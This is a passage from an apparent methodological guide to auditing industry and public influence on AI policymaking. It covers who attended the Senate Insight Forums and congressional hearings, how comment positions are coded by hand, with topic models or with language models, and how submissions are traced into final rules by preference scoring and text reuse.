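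The nine forums had 165 places. Of the first 108 guests, 44 (41 per cent) came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Unions had 13 of the first 127 places and two at the last two forums, a total of 15, or 9 per cent of all places. That is four times their share of witnesses at ordinary hearings since 1960, and no union witnesses testified at the six public hearings Leach studied. But five of the 15 union places were at one forum about the workforce.

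These totals treat all nine meetings as equal. About 60 per cent of the guests at the first were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and more than 65 senators came. Far fewer attended later. One way to allow for this is to count each guest once for every senator present:

| Forum | Guests | From companies, investors or trade associations | Senators |
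|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | about 13 | 65 |
| Eighth (catastrophic risks) | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Ninth (national security) | 21 | 10 | 9 |

Industry had half of the 60 places at these three forums. Counting each guest once for every senator who attended raises its share to 57 per cent (977 of 1,721 guest–senator pairs). This weighting is crude, since some senators stayed for only part of a meeting and senators could not ask questions at the first forum.

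The forums were closed to the press and, unlike hearings, left no public transcript. Some guests published written statements, but an auditor has to rely on what guests told reporters about the discussion itself. Several guests told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of speaking time. Another guest, the racial equity consultant Dominique Harrison, said there was no time to raise bias in banking again.

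Some guests at the forums preferred meeting in private. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, quotes Mike Capps, the head of an AI company, who thought the senators were well prepared and that nobody was performing for television. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the closed format a consequential mistake. Both views could be right, since privacy can improve a conversation while preventing outsiders from checking it. Private sessions have also continued since the forums. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for one in September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, all known for their warnings about AI. An audit limited to public hearings would miss that event, whose guest list leaned in the opposite direction from the forums'.

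### Making a count for 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of who testified at AI hearings in the 2025–26 Congress. The Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) covers 28 earlier hearings, but it analyses what lawmakers said, and its publisher is a technology industry coalition. An auditor can build a count from the committees' own witness pages, and three hearings from 2025 are enough to show how:

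| House committee | Majority's witnesses | Minority's witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce, May | US Chamber of Commerce, R Street Institute, an investor | AI Now Institute |
| Oversight, September | Consumer Technology Association, Foundation for American Innovation | Brookings Institution |
| Judiciary, September | R Street Institute, University of Texas, Stimson Center | Not named |

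The first row draws on the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. The second is easy to fill in because the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) labels the minority's witness. The third draws on Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary that mentions Democratic witnesses at the Judiciary hearing without naming them. Counting only the people it names would make the hearing look entirely one-sided, so the auditor needs the official list before filling in the third row.

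The first two rows contain seven witnesses. Three (43 per cent) represent business, two from trade associations and one an investor, and the other four come from think tanks and research institutes. None comes from an AI developer, a union or the general public. The majority chose all three business witnesses. If the auditor treated these hearings as a random sample of AI hearings, the true business share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent, so a usable count needs dozens of hearings.

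Counting people as well as seats shows which witnesses testify repeatedly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified at both the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary hearings. In the same batch of four hearings, Akin Gump's summary also lists Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings at two, Oversight and Financial Services. An unofficial website, *Congressional Witnesses*, lists about 3,570 people, apparently with the number of times each has appeared. It could help to find repeat witnesses, whom the auditor should then check against official records.

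The auditor should record each hearing's title too, because it often reveals what the chair wants to hear. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), held on 1 December, was subtitled "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". Two months earlier, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents, with prominent researchers and legal experts as witnesses, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Averaging the two hearings would hide that the committees had asked different questions.

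### State legislatures and other parliaments

State hearings can be more open than those in Congress. In California, a committee usually hears a few main witnesses on each side of a bill, and then anyone present can come to the microphone to give a name, an organisation and a position. An auditor should count the two groups separately, because only the main witnesses have reserved time. This is practical because CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, publishes searchable transcripts of the state's hearings in its Digital Democracy database.

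Many states have also set up special committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of their reports, found that industry seemed to play the most central role in most committees, followed by government and academia. In one committee, 19 of 35 outside participants (54 per cent) came from industry, and few panels included unions or community groups. One weakness of these reports as evidence is that each committee describes its own consultation. Connecticut's report mentions more than 20 speakers from around the world with expertise in AI, which gives little indication of whose interests they represented.

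Helene Helboe Pedersen, Darren Halpin and Anne Rasmussen compared who gives evidence to committees in the British, Danish and Dutch parliaments, and found that it depends partly on how committees gather evidence. Marc Geddes found that men and people based in London predominated among witnesses to House of Commons committees. A panel that balances industry and civil society can therefore still draw on a narrow group. David Coen and Alexander Katsaitis explain interest groups' access to European Parliament hearings partly by what the committees need to know, which is similar to Ban and colleagues' explanation for Congress.

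British committees choose their witnesses but also publish written evidence that anyone can submit, so their records can also help separate who wants to be heard from whom the committee chooses to hear. Suppose 100 organisations, 30 of them from industry, send written evidence to an inquiry on AI, and the committee questions 20 of the 100, ten of them from industry. Industry then accounts for 30 per cent of the submissions and 50 per cent of the witnesses, a ratio of 1.7. If the committee had drawn its witnesses at random from the 100, it would have picked ten or more from industry only about 3 per cent of the time. The committee therefore probably preferred industry witnesses, perhaps for a good reason such as their technical knowledge. Committees also invite people who sent nothing, and the auditor should count those separately.

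### Speaking time, order and questions

Witnesses on the same panel can receive very different amounts of attention. Committees usually give each witness about five minutes for an opening statement, so the differences appear mostly during questioning. In the House, each member normally gets five minutes for questions and decides whom to ask.

Take an invented hearing with four witnesses and 60 questions. Some of the questions ask for information, and others mainly make a political point.

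| Witness | Share of seats | All questions | Questions seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company executive | 25% | 30 (50%) | 12 (33%) |
| Professor | 25% | 12 (20%) | 10 (28%) |
| Think tank analyst | 25% | 12 (20%) | 9 (25%) |
| Union official | 25% | 6 (10%) | 5 (14%) |

The executive received twice an equal share of the questions, but most of those were speeches or attacks. Of the questions that sought information, the executive received 1.3 times an equal share. The union official received well below an equal share on both measures.

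In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You scored members' questions in hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 for grandstanding, meaning political messaging, and for analytical engagement. Both parties grandstanded more when questioning researchers, especially those from think tanks and on polarised subjects. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, particularly with university scholars. Think tanks' share of witness seats would therefore overstate how much members tried to learn from them.

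The order in which witnesses speak may matter because members come and go. According to Miller, Schumer framed the forum on national security around competition with China, then put the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. An auditor can record who received the chair's first question, who sat on the first panel, and how many members were there. The House Oversight Committee's attendance sheet for its September 2025 hearing lists ten members and has a mark beside six. It also gives the start and end times, which are 77 minutes apart. Three witnesses shared that time with the members.

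Official transcripts are a better source for these measures than news reports, though the printed version can take months to appear. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of congressional questions and answers, compares the number and length of remarks across committees. An auditor building a new dataset should match speakers by full name, since the remarks of two people with the same surname at one hearing could otherwise be counted as one witness's.

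### Does testimony change anything?

Ban and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by the sociologist Paul Burstein, that found information aired at hearings had affected the content and fate of bills. Such findings are hard to interpret because chairs choose the witnesses. A chair who wants a bill to pass will invite its supporters, and the bill may then pass because the chair wanted it to. Favourable testimony would be correlated with passage even if it had no influence on the committee.

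Dates can rule out some claims of influence. The four hosts of the Insight Forums introduced an AI bill when they announced the second forum, so nothing guests said at that forum could have shaped the text as introduced. Guests could have influenced the roadmap that the hosts published in May 2024, which recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. Industry guests had pressed for research funding at the second forum. But an academic at a later forum, Julia Stoyanovich, also hoped for more research money, and the hosts may have favoured the idea from the start, so the match doesn't show that industry guests caused the recommendation.

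The Judiciary hearing in September 2025 gives some support to people who doubt that hearings are meant to inform anyone. Its chair called it "perhaps the last" before the committee took up legislation, and all three Republican witnesses named in Akin Gump's summary argued for federal law to override state AI rules. The committee's majority was probably building a case for something it already wanted to do.

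Ban, Park and You (2025), in *How Congress Gathers Information*, accept that legislators choose witnesses who suit their goals, but argue that hearings still help shape policy. The change in witnesses between exploratory hearings and hearings on a bill supports this view, since a committee interested only in display would have less reason to seek out technical experts before it had a bill to promote. This evidence isn't conclusive, because experts also make a committee look serious. Ban, Park and You's book, *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), goes further and argues that party competition gives interest groups openings to control what legislators learn.

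Witnesses still have interests when there are no cameras. At the forum on catastrophic risks, Schumer asked each guest to estimate the probability that AI would end in disaster. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial stake in AI. Even if a hearing is purely for show, its witness list still shows whom the majority wanted the public to hear, so it is good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence.

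## Measuring what participants ask for and what evidence they bring

After counting who took part, an auditor has to record what each participant asked for. Researchers mainly do this by coding positions by hand, modeling topics, placing each text on a scale, or having a language model extract the requests. The methods that take less labor tend to miss whether a participant is for or against something, which is the information an influence study needs most.

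### Coding positions by hand

The coder lists the issues in dispute, usually the provisions of a proposed rule, and records whether each letter writer wants each provision stricter (+1), unchanged (0) or looser (−1). Suppose a rule on hiring software would make employers notify applicants, audit the software for bias every year and let a person review rejections. A software vendor and a union write in, and neither mentions human review.

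| | Notice | Audit | Human review | Average without blanks | Average with blanks as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 0 | −1 | blank | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Union | +1 | +1 | blank | +1.00 | +0.67 |

The gap between them is 1.5 points if the coder leaves out the blanks and 1.0 if the coder treats silence as approval. Leaving out the blanks is usually better, since a writer may skip a provision for lack of space or because an ally is covering it.

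Human readers cope well with conditional requests, such as "we support annual audits if the vendor chooses the auditor", but they are slow. Two people who both spent half an hour on each of 700 letters would need 700 hours between them. A coder who sees Meta's letterhead may also expect a request for looser rules and find one that isn't there, so it helps to remove names before coding. A weighted form of Cohen's kappa can measure agreement between coders. It penalises confusing "stricter" with "looser" more than confusing "stricter" with "unchanged".

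### Positions on the EU AI Act

A questionnaire saves most of this work because respondents rate the options themselves. The political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith used one in a 2024 study of the EU AI Act. It came from the European Commission's consultation between February and June 2020, which asked the public how the Commission should regulate AI. They averaged each respondent's ratings, from 1 to 5, on six possible concerns about AI, such as safety and discrimination, and on six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight. Of 1,216 responses, they dropped 460 that did not identify the sender, along with those from private citizens and from organisations outside the EU, which left 505.

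| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less worried than the other groups and wanted a less demanding law, but the gap was only about half a point, and even companies rated the requirements as important. The wording may partly explain why the gap was so small, since a company and a union can both call human oversight "very important" and want quite different laws. Respondents' written comments differed more sharply than their ratings. Digital Europe, an industry group, warned against burdensome requirements, while a trade union wanted to ban software that makes decisions about workers if nobody can explain its results.

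Respondents gave these ratings before the Commission had drafted the Act and more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so the ratings reflect opening positions and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Topic models

A topic model sorts texts without a codebook. The classic version treats each letter as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities:

share of a word in a letter = sum over topics of (topic's share of the letter × word's share of the topic)

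Suppose a letter is 70 per cent about copyright and 30 per cent about jobs, and "artist" makes up 2 per cent of the words in the copyright topic and 0.5 per cent in the jobs topic. Under the model, "artist" should then make up 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55 per cent of the letter. The software starts with the words in all the letters and estimates the topics and mixtures that would best reproduce them. The researcher chooses how many topics to look for, reads the most typical words of each one and gives it a name. A topic named "regulation" in a 10-topic model may split into five in a 40-topic model.

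Newer tools convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and group texts with similar embeddings. They struggle with letters from the public, which often cover several subjects. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes a remedy tested on citizens' contributions to a public consultation. Software first splits each contribution into separate opinions, then rewrites each opinion so that it makes sense alone. This improved the grouping considerably, but the auditor should keep the original text alongside the rewritten version because the analysis is then based on the software's wording.

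Topic models are good at identifying what people wrote about, but they often can't distinguish what those people wanted. A letter in favor of tighter export controls on AI chips uses nearly the same words as one in favor of looser controls, so a topic model usually assigns both to the same topic.

### Placing texts on a scale

Text scaling tries to estimate whether a participant wants stricter or looser rules. One method, Wordscores, starts with two reference letters whose positions the researcher already knows, for example one from a participant who wants strict rules (+1) and one from a participant who wants few (−1). Suppose "innovation" appears twice per 1,000 words in the strict letter and eight times in the other. The word's score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6. If "harm" appears nine times in the strict letter and once in the other, it scores +0.8. A new letter that uses "innovation"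 three times and "harm" once gets the average of the four word scores, −0.25, which places it slightly towards fewer rules.

The method measures vocabulary, so if a union writes "innovation is no excuse" three times, the method places it closer to the companies it is criticising. Genre causes similar errors, because a law firm's letter and a nurse's letter will differ in most of their words even if they ask for the same thing.

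A language model can take negation into account when it scores each letter, but its scores can still differ from stakeholders' own ratings. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested this on submissions about the EU AI Act from 2020 and 2021, using 348 stakeholders who had provided both a written text and answers to a questionnaire. A model scored each text five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The five runs agreed almost perfectly, at over 0.99 on a measure where 1 is identical. But the correlation with the stakeholders' own ratings was only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

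Much of the mismatch probably arises because the prompt focused on whether the text discussed safety risks, while the questionnaire measured how concerned the respondent was. An association that spent three pages arguing that existing law already covers those risks could score high on the first and low on the second.

The errors also differed by stakeholder type. On a standardised scale, business associations seemed a full point more worried in their texts than in their questionnaires, while public authorities seemed 0.7 points less worried. A researcher with only the texts might therefore have missed much of the gap that Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith found between business and everyone else.

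Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that associations may stress risks in public to look responsible, but note that their data can't reveal motives. They also treat the questionnaire as the more private setting, which is doubtful because they collected both the texts and the answers from the Commission's public website. The study covers one model and one prompt, and a prompt that asked about the strength of concern might do better. Still, if an auditor reruns a model and gets the same scores, this shows only that the model is consistent.

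### Extracting requests with a quotation for each

The fourth method makes a language model's labels easier to check by requiring a quotation for every one. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, applied it to 4,322 submissions on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. Their software works in five steps:

1. It converts attached PDF files to text and removes headers, page numbers and garbled pages.
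2. It splits the text into paragraphs and skips those that look like noise. Short replies typed into the web form stay whole.
3. A language model reads each passage and assigns one or more of seven topics set in advance, or a new topic if none fits.
4. For every topic, the model must copy out at least one supporting quotation word for word.
5. The researchers search for each quotation in the original paragraph.

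The model produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. The search, which allowed for small differences in the text, found 99.1 per cent of the quotations. The model may have altered or made up the other 190 or so.

The new topics were useful because they included concerns missing from the Commission's list, such as age verification and the ownership of digital goods. But because the model read each passage separately, it produced 1,458 labels, with overlaps such as "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Merging similar labels, partly by hand, reduced the total to 224.

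Bertaglia and colleagues found that the worst errors happened before the text reached the model. If the conversion software reads straight across a two-column page, no prompt can repair the text. The paragraph filter is a particular problem for an audit of influence. It scores paragraphs higher for length and for the share of characters that are letters, and lower for digits, so it handles tables and lists of recommendations badly. In a long submission, a line such as "Report within 15 days" might never reach the model, although it could be the most important request in the document.

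A label can also be wrong even when its quotation is genuine, and the researchers have not yet evaluated the quality of the topics. The labels don't record positions either, so a parents' group that wants age checks and a privacy group that opposes them would both be labeled "Age Verification", each with an accurate quotation.

An auditor can adapt the method by having the model list each request with the provision, the change requested, its direction and a quotation. People should then read a sample of letters in full. Suppose they find 200 requests in 50 letters, while the model lists 180, of which 160 are right. Its precision is 160/180, or 89 per cent, and its recall is 160/200, or 80 per cent. Checking quotations can improve precision but not recall, because a request that the model missed has no quotation to check.

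Omissions from a summary matter most when they mainly affect one side. Mahajan audited official summaries of two topics in Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy by measuring how closely each submission's meaning matched the nearest summary sentences. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The poorly covered submissions were concentrated among those that criticised educational technology or expressed distrust of technology and its oversight. Someone who read only the summaries would have thought the public was more comfortable with AI than it was.

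### What commenters wanted from the AI Action Plan

Three groups of researchers used versions of these methods on the comments about the White House's AI Action Plan, all working from the 10,068 responses that the government published. NITRD, the federal research programme that posted them, first removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request, so we can't tell from the published file how many people wrote in.

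The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from the submissions and built a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 of the submissions, or 93 per cent, came from individuals. Most of these were very short and hostile to AI, and about 95 per cent concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 organisations most likely to have substantive ideas, an average of between six and seven each.

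IFP grouped the recommendations into 20 topics. The most common were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Frontier AI developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Advocacy groups concentrated on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. Recommendations on the same topic can ask for different things, which a list of topics doesn't show. Of the 194 recommendations on export controls, most asked for stronger or more effective controls, but many asked the government to streamline them and reduce the burden on American companies.

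IFP describes the requests only within eight topics that overlap with its own interests, and these exclude two of the three most popular topics. The 4,784 recommendations are also a poor guide to what the public wanted, because they come from the 7 per cent of submissions that individuals did not write.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and had a language model sort the full set into six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". Beforehand, they compared two models, which agreed on about 99 per cent of institution types and 85 per cent of worldviews. The 99 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because 97 per cent of the comments they kept were classed as "Civil Society". If the test comments had a similar mix, the models would have agreed on institution type about 95 per cent of the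 time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.8.

The "Civil Society" type groups individuals, universities and charities with PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and every trade association, including the US Chamber of Commerce. Its totals mostly reflect thousands of individuals who wrote about copyright, so they are a poor measure of the organisations in it.

Some of the instructions to the model also settled the result in advance. The model had to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The government had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so a university that repeated the phrase could have received that label. The model also discarded 485 comments as vague, off-topic or unserious. In one of them, the commenter wrote that AI had no place in America's future, which is a clear position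 even without policy detail.

The close reading is more informative, although the researchers chose the 45 submissions and 16 came from large technology companies. Google, Meta and several venture capital firms wanted federal law to override state AI rules, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed to state legislatures' existing work on fairness. Companies disagreed about openness and testing. Meta opposed export controls on openly released models, while Anthropic wanted export limits on some models and mandatory tests for national security risks.

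### Comparing topics with the finished plan

Carvão and colleagues published their analysis in June 2025, a month before the plan appeared, so they could not compare the two. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Whose Voice Counts?*, using topic modelling and word frequencies. They found that individuals wrote mainly about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more interested in its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less prominence to individuals' concerns.

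The finding plausibly describes the plan's text, since the plan does not mention copyright, the most common subject among individuals. But it is weak evidence that companies influenced the plan.

The administration had chosen many of the topics before anyone commented. Suppose the plan gives 40 per cent of its text to infrastructure, 30 per cent to security and 30 per cent to deregulation. Companies' letters give those topics 40, 30 and 20 per cent, and copyright 10 per cent. Individuals' letters give them 5, 5 and 0 per cent, and copyright 90 per cent. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for each topic gives an overlap with the plan of 90 per cent for companies and 10 per cent for individuals. But if the president's order of January 2025, which commissioned the plan, had the same mix of topics, companies' letters would overlap with the order by 90 per cent too. Their overlap with the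 plan would then not be evidence that the administration had responded to them. An auditor should therefore also calculate each group's overlap with the order, and treat only the increase from the order to the plan as possible evidence of responsiveness.

Some requests had wide support. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. It found that the plan met widespread calls for AI education and training, and that President Biden's order on AI had also supported such training, so a group that asked for it in 2025 would probably have got it from either president.

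A government can also take a position on a topic that its policy document leaves out. On the day the White House released the plan, President Trump said in a speech that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. A comparison of topics would show that the plan left out copyright but would miss the president's position, which was not the one most of the individual commenters wanted.

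Finally, researchers can disagree about what counts as a match. Under the plan, states could lose federal AI funding over their regulations, and IAPP lists this pressure among the ideas that went beyond the comments. But Carvão and colleagues found that several of the largest companies and investors had asked the federal government to override state rules. An auditor who treats the funding threat as partly meeting that request would attribute the idea to industry instead of the administration.

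### The theory of information capture

The evidence participants bring may give some of them an advantage. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that groups can gain control over a regulation by supplying more technical information than officials and rival groups can handle. She calls this information capture, and it does not require bribery or false claims.

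The mechanism works because the agency must answer significant comments and participants can send as much as they like. A company that might later sue the agency therefore has good reason to file every objection and study, and little reason to select the best ones. The agency's staff spend their time answering that company. A small charity can't afford experts to check 2,000 pages, so it makes only a few points or drops out. Wagner blames Congress and the courts for never requiring anyone to filter the information, which is the "filter failure" in her title.

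If the theory holds for AI, companies should supply more information than other commenters, their information should be more technical, and other groups should find it hard to respond to.

### Testing the theory on AI comments

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 2,664 longer comments on AI. They used a language model to find the citations and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. A regression then estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same, typical length:

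| Commenter | Compared with business | Estimated citations |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also note that companies calling for "evidence-based" AI policy supplied less documented evidence than most other groups.

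The result is a fair test of how densely companies document their claims, but a weaker test of Wagner's theory, which is about volume. The researchers compared comments of equal length, so the comparison can't show whether companies overwhelm agencies by writing longer ones. They also left out supplementary attachments, where much of the bulk would be. And many of the 40 dockets only asked for information, so companies had less reason to submit large amounts of material than they would in a dispute over a binding rule.

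The researchers also expected companies to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study had found in the food industry's submissions on public health. Just over half of the 779 commenters they examined cited themselves at least once, with no reliable difference between companies and other groups. But 38 commenters, or 5 per cent, accounted for 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55 per cent), an average of 55 each. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Any risk of information capture in these comments comes from a few prolific organisations of several types.

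Of companies' citations to their own research, 64 per cent were to preprints (papers released before peer review), compared with 39 per cent for universities. Commenters of all types often cited other people's preprints, so the difference is specific to self-citation. The company figure is based on only 117 citations.

### Which concerns each group raises

Spangher and colleagues think their data support Wagner. They had a language model assign one main concern to each claim in DOCKET, which covers federal rules of all kinds.

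| Commenter | Economic | Legal | Safety | Scientific or technical | Environment or health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63% | 6% | 2% | 15% | 8% |
| Law firms | 13% | 67% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Labour unions | 30% | 3% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Expert organisations | 25% | 7% | 2% | 14% | 36% |
| Advocacy groups | 10% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 54% |
| Individuals | 7% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 55% |

Federal agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and courts can overturn rules on legal grounds. Spangher and colleagues argue that industry and law firms therefore concentrate on arguments agencies must address, while individuals weaken their case by spreading their claims across many concerns.

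Different groups comment on different rules, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Within the same docket, the groups' concerns still differed by 0.18 on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 0.42 between dockets. A simpler explanation than capture is that companies write about costs because they will pay them, just as unions write about safety because their members get hurt. Nothing in the table shows that officials were overwhelmed or that rival groups gave up.

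The two studies can therefore both be right. Companies may cite few sources and still frame most of their arguments in the terms that agencies have to answer. To test Wagner's theory directly, an auditor would have to measure the total pages each group submitted, including attachments, and check whether smaller groups stopped commenting on the most technical provisions. The table can't replace a count for AI dockets, where environmental claims are probably rarer and claims about copyright or discrimination more common.

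### What a citation count cannot show

A citation count weights every source equally, whether it is a randomised trial or a company's blog post, and whether it supports the claim or contradicts it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the context of the citations, and that they do not know what many of the cited websites contain or what effect any citation had on officials.

Useful evidence may also come without a citation. An agency may learn more from a developer's own unpublished test results, or from a welfare claimant's account of how an automated system stopped a payment, than from a professor's submission with 30 references. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, both of which can be given without citations.

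An advocacy group can cite 40 sources for a single conclusion, so a long reference list does not show that a commenter is impartial. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options before policymakers, because those organisations cited more of every kind of source. But the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported.

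An auditor can learn more by checking a sample of citations by hand and recording whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and who wrote and paid for it. Funding can matter. Tran and colleagues point to research on tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that had not been peer reviewed.

Suppose a company's letter on medical AI cites 12 sources. Its own staff wrote six, it paid for three more, and one of the remaining three doesn't support the claim. A patients' group cites five sources, all independent and relevant. The company leads 12 to 5 on a simple count, but the patients' group leads 5 to 2 on independent sources that support the argument. The auditor should report both counts, because the company's own studies may be the only tests anyone has run on its product.

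## Testing whether submissions changed the text

Once an auditor knows what each participant asked for, there are three main ways to check what they got. The auditor can score how close the outcome came to each participant's position (preference attainment), search the final version for participants' own wording (text reuse), or trace each duty or exemption from draft to final and link it to the comments about it (provision matching). All three measure responsiveness rather than influence.

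### Preference attainment

Take the invented rule on software that reads medical scans, whose draft requires developers to report serious malfunctions within 3 days. A patients' group wants 1 day, hospitals want 10 and a seller wants 15. This time the agency settles on 10. The auditor places every position on one scale, here from 1 to 15 days, and calculates:

score = 1 − (distance between outcome and position ÷ length of the scale)

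| | Wanted | Score for the draft (3 days) | Score for the final rule (10 days) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' group | 1 day | 0.86 | 0.36 | −0.50 |
| Hospitals | 10 days | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Seller | 15 days | 0.14 | 0.64 | +0.50 |

The last column is usually the most useful, because a high final score may only mean that the agency already agreed with the participant when it wrote the draft. The hospitals and the seller gained equally, and the scores can't show whose letter influenced the text, or whether either did.

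Participants can distort the scores by exaggerating. If the seller had asked for 30 days while hoping for 15, the scale would run from 1 to 30. The seller's score would fall from 0.64 to 0.31, so a satisfied company would appear to have lost. The patients' group's score would rise from 0.36 to 0.69, although the group got nothing more. An auditor can limit this by setting the ends of the scale beforehand, for example at the shortest and longest deadlines in comparable rules.

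Defensive lobbying is harder to score. A company that supports the draft scores 1 if the text stays the same, whether its letter made no difference or stopped a rival's amendment.

Many requests, such as one to exempt small firms, have no natural scale, so coders record whether the participant got all, part or none of what it asked for. *Policy Influence* scored whole coalitions this way, which avoids counting one request 50 times when 50 allies repeat it. Coders should also note how much each request matters, since an exemption from the whole rule is worth more to a firm than an extra week to file a form.

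### Text reuse

Groups often propose exact wording for a rule, and officials sometimes adopt it. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the language of each comment submitted by a nationally representative sample of interest groups between 2000 and 2016 overlapped with the final rule. They used the overlap as a measure of lobbying success, and found no evidence that it was connected to the revolving door between government and lobbying.

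Overlap alone can mislead, because commenters quote the draft. Suppose the final version of the rule on scans reads "Developers must report serious malfunctions within 10 days of confirming the cause." The hospitals had proposed exactly that sentence. The patients' group had written "Developers must report serious malfunctions within 3 days, not later." Cutting each comment into overlapping runs of three words gives:

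| | Runs in the comment | Also in the final rule | Of those, not in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 10 | 10 (100%) | 6 |
| Patients' group | 8 | 4 (50%) | 0 |

Half of the wording in the patients' group's submission appears in the rule, even though the rule rejected the group's request. All of the matching runs of words were already in the draft, so none remain once the auditor removes those. The hospitals' submission still has six matching runs, all from the words that changed the deadline.

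The auditor should also remove stock legal phrases and wording that comes from shared sources. The final EU AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. If a company had recommended the OECD definition, its submission would match the Act's definition even though the company wrote none of it.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. If the hospitals had written "ten days from diagnosis of the fault is realistic", the software would have found almost no shared wording, even though they got the deadline they wanted. Text reuse therefore tends to detect more influence from participants whose lawyers draft in the style of regulations than from people who describe a problem in their own words.

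The same software can measure how much a rule changed between two versions. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) compared the texts that agencies sent to the White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, with the published rules. Measuring the amount of altered text is more informative than the government's own record, which shows only whether a rule changed during review and, as Haeder and Yackee point out, counts even a change in punctuation. In *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a review of research on rulemaking, Yackee (2019) reports her and Haeder's later estimate that the content of highly contentious rules changed by 18 per cent on average during this final review between 2005 and 2011.

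White House review of a final rule takes place after the comment period closes. An auditor who compares only the proposed and final rules may credit commenters with changes the White House required, so it is worth obtaining the version the agency sent for review, if available.

### Applying it to AI bills and the AI Act

Text-reuse analysis suits legislation as well as regulation, because organisations circulate model bills. The best-known US example is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together companies and state legislators. Hertel-Fernandez (2022) describes it as a major way for companies to seek policy change, and quotes a business magazine that called it a "bill laundry" for corporate proposals.

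To test state AI bills in the same way, an auditor would collect model bills and draft language from trade associations, companies and advocacy groups, and record the date of each. The software would compare every bill with every earlier document. Dates matter because an association may have copied its model from an existing bill. State legislators also borrow from each other, so a phrase could pass from an association's model into one bill and from there into nine others. Counting these as ten separate successes for the association would exaggerate its effort, though it might fairly describe its reach.

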